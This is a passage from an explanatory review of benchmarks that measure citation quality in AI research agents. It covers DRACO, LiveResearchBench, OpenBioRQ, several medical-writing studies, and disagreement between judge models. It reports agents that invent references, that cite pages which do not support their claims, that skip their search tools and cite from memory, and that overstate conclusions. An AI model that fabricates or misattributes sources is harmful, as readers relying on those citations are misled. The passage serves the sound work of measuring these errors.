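*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, allows a direct comparison of models with and without a company's research software. Its 100 tasks come from difficult requests that people made to Perplexity's research agent in September and October 2025. Each task has about 39 criteria written by experts. About five of these concern citations, and they mainly cover whether the report cites the right primary documents rather than whether each cited page supports its sentence.

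The table gives the citation score, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, and the overall score from each of three judges. All scores are out of 100.

| System | Citation quality | Overall: Gemini 3 Pro | Overall: GPT-5.2 | Overall: Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research with Opus 4.6 | 64.6 | 70.5 | 50.4 | 75.5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research with Opus 4.5 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 43.3 | 70.3 |
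| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 56.2 | 59.8 | 42.7 | 70.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 51.5 | 59.0 | 37.8 | 61.4 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 45.8 | 52.1 | 31.7 | 49.4 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 42.5 | 41.9 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 42.1 | 46.7 | 31.9 | 58.7 |

Compared with ordinary search tools, Perplexity's agent raised the citation score of Claude Opus 4.5 by 20 points and that of Opus 4.6 by 8. Opus 4.6 scored 14 points higher than Opus 4.5 with ordinary search tools, but only 2 points higher inside the agent. A good research system can therefore remove much of the difference between two models' scores. Opus 4.5's gain probably didn't come mainly from reading more, because the model read only about 15% more text inside the agent than outside it.

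Perplexity ranks first on its own benchmark, so the result calls for some caution. However, it made the test harder for its own agent by choosing requests after which users seemed dissatisfied with the agent, and by having reviewers send a task back for revision if the agent scored above 90%.

In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) also found that the software around a model can improve citation but has drawbacks. They tested 17 systems on 100 tasks and scored citation association, which reflects whether factual claims have a source attached, not whether the source supports them. GPT-5 with web search scored 69.0. The same model scored 77.2 inside Open Deep Research and 81.4 inside Deerflow+, both multi-agent systems. The researchers had improved Deerflow+ themselves.

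But the multi-agent versions answered less of the question. GPT-5 scored 83.4 for coverage with ordinary search, compared with 65.3 in Open Deep Research and 61.6 in Deerflow+. Wang and colleagues think these systems lose information when the pages they collect no longer fit in the context window. By contrast, OpenAI's o3 research agent covered most of what the user had asked for, with a coverage score of 85.0, but left many statements without a source. Its association score of 30.9 was the lowest of all 17 systems.

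### How much depends on the task

Even within a single study, systems can rank differently on different tasks. Wang and colleagues counted invalid links, irrelevant pages and unsupported claims in reports by three of the stronger systems. When the task was to gather information widely, GPT-5 averaged 19 citation errors per report, Open Deep Research 30 and Grok-4 Deep Research 47. For market analysis, the averages rose to 65 for GPT-5, 74 for Grok-4 and 92 for Open Deep Research, which dropped from second place to last.

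These are counts, so a report with more citations has more chances to go wrong, and a claim with five bad citations can add five errors. Even so, a reader would have dozens of errors to find in a market analysis. In most cases, the cited page worked and was relevant but didn't support the claim. Attaching more sources isn't enough. Open Deep Research, running GPT-5, did better than GPT-5 with ordinary search on citation association but made more citation errors in both kinds of task.

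#### Unanswered questions in biomedicine

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) collects 12,553 biomedical questions that researchers have not yet answered. Agents work on them with tools that search ten biomedical sources, such as PubMed. Because the agents have no known answer to repeat, a good response has to present real evidence and admit what remains uncertain.

Jeong checked 4,863 citations by three models, and only 0.7% pointed to a record that didn't exist. Of the citations to real records, 15.9% led to a paper that didn't support the claim, based on a model's grading. In one case, a model named the right mRNA vaccine trial and described the vaccine's efficacy roughly correctly, but the identifier it gave belonged to an eye study with no mention of vaccines.

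| Model | Citations to real records | Wrong paper, GLM-5.1 as judge | Wrong paper, Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Hard questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% | 11.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% | 26.6% |

The last column covers 657 especially hard questions and counts a question as solved if the response earns at least half the points on a checklist. GLM-5.1 did best of the three models but also cited the wrong paper most often. Its citation result is based on only 97 citations. Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 have far more, and whichever of the two did better on the questions also cited the wrong paper more often.

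Hard questions also led some agents to skip searching. DeepSeek-V4 answered without using any tool in 31% of cases on one set of questions and 62% on a harder set. On the harder set, GLM-5.1 did so in 65% of cases and Qwen3.6 in 22%. An agent that skips its tools has to take any citations from memory, so it can make the same errors as a model without access to search.

Jeong also gave the 657 hard questions to three stronger models, but didn't check their citations. Gemini 3 Pro solved 37%, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 49% and GPT-5.5 solved 67%. GPT-5.5 solved 61% without tools, so its score is weak evidence of how well it used or cited sources.

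#### Medical reports

Tests of medical writing have found many more invented references than Jeong did. Wong, Ong and colleagues (2026) review several of these tests in *Deep Research Agents*, a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. In one 2025 test, Keplinger and colleagues had five research agents write a literature review in dermatology. About 95% of the references from OpenAI's agent led to an identifiable work, and about 70% were correct in every detail. About half the references from the Perplexity and Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) agents had fake authors or titles.

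According to Wong and colleagues, even OpenAI's agent, the best in that test, subtly misreported its sources in more than half of its cited statements.

The gap between about 50% fake references and 0.7% probably has several causes. The dermatology agents are older, and they had to write out full academic references, while Jeong's agents could copy an identifier from a database record. A small comparison of answers about surgery for hypospadias, a condition of the urethra in boys, also suggests that database access matters. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers could verify all 47 references from OpenEvidence, which draws on medical databases, but classified 13 of DeepSeek's 39 references and 5 of ChatGPT-4o's 33 as fabricated.

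Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none of its 40 references in that comparison, but 34 were general mentions of guidelines, with too little detail to identify a document. Only 3 of the 40 were verifiable, which places it far behind OpenEvidence on that measure, although the two are level on fabricated references.

The prompt can also favour one system. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, asked four agents to review research on eye measurements as signs of disease elsewhere in the body. They had ChatGPT-4o adapt their prompt for OpenAI's agent, which then produced the most convincing draft. They also listed essential papers to cite, which makes the task easier than an ordinary request. They ran the tests in February and March 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current products.

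### How much depends on the judge

The measured error rate can depend on which model judges the citations. GLM-5.1 found that 15.9% of the citations in Jeong's study led to the wrong paper, one and a half times the 10.6% that Claude Opus 4.7 found. Both models read only titles and abstracts, but a check of 149 citations against the full text gave a rate of 16.1%, close to GLM-5.1's. People without medical training flagged fewer citations than the models did, and no medical experts have checked the verdicts yet.

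The treatment of partial support affects measured accuracy more than the choice of judge does. GLM-5.1 rated 37% of the citations as fully supported and 47% as partially supported, so counting partial support as accurate raises accuracy from 37% to 84%. That 47-point difference is larger than the 38-point gap between the best and worst models from the three large companies on Onweller and colleagues' Fact Check. The exact split is uncertain, however, because Jeong gives the partial share as 28% elsewhere in the paper.

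Judges can also disagree about which system is better. *DRACO* describes its ranking as stable across judges, and all three judges ranked the same four systems highest. Lower down, Gemini 3 Pro scored OpenAI's o3 agent five points above Claude Opus 4.5 with search, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored Opus 4.5 nine points above o3. Sonnet may favour text by a model from the same family. GPT-5.2 scored the two almost equally.

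### Rankings across studies

The research agents from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity appear in several studies, so their rankings can be compared. Higher is better in every row.

| What the study measured | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of citations whose page supports the claim, spring 2025 (Du and colleagues) | 78.0% | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| Supported citations per report, same reports | 40.8 | 111.2 | 31.3 |
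| Citation association, 2025 (Wang and colleagues) | 30.9 | 64.6 | 52.1 |
| Citation accuracy, August 2025 (Narayanan Venkit and colleagues) | 79.1% | 50.3% | 58.0% |
| Citation quality, early 2026 (*DRACO*) | 45.8 | 51.5 | 64.6 |

Each company comes both first and last at least once. The first two rows describe the same reports, so Perplexity's drop from first place to last must come from the change in measure. Its agent cited accurately but gave few citations. Between the other rows, the products also changed. OpenAI's agent ran on GPT-5 in August 2025 but on the older o3 in *DRACO*, by which time Perplexity's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the differences therefore reflect different versions, and a company's name is a poor guide to citation quality.

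The same versions of two Claude models also rank in opposite order on two tests. In *DRACO*, Claude Opus 4.6 with search scored 14 points higher than Opus 4.5 on citation quality, but Opus 4.5 scored 23 points higher on Onweller and colleagues' Fact Check. *DRACO* gives points for citing the documents that experts expected, so a report loses points for omitting them. Fact Check scores only the citations a report contains, so a model can do well by citing little and keeping to safe claims. The tasks, search tools and judges also differed, and the published results can't separate their effects.

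The ranking of models changes again when they are judged on overstatement. Anthropic's models did better on average than OpenAI's on Fact Check, but SmoothScore found fewer overstated conclusions in reports by two GPT-5.6 models than in those by Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5. The two tests covered different generations of models and measured different faults.

None of the studies in this comparison tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The closest evidence covers slightly older models and other kinds of error. For example, Anthropic reports that hallucination is "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but hallucination includes many errors unrelated to citations. With SmoothScore, about half of Sonnet 5's main conclusions still went materially beyond their sources. The newest models may well cite more accurately than the ones in these tables, but the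 mixed results for successive Claude and GPT versions are a reason to test whether they do.
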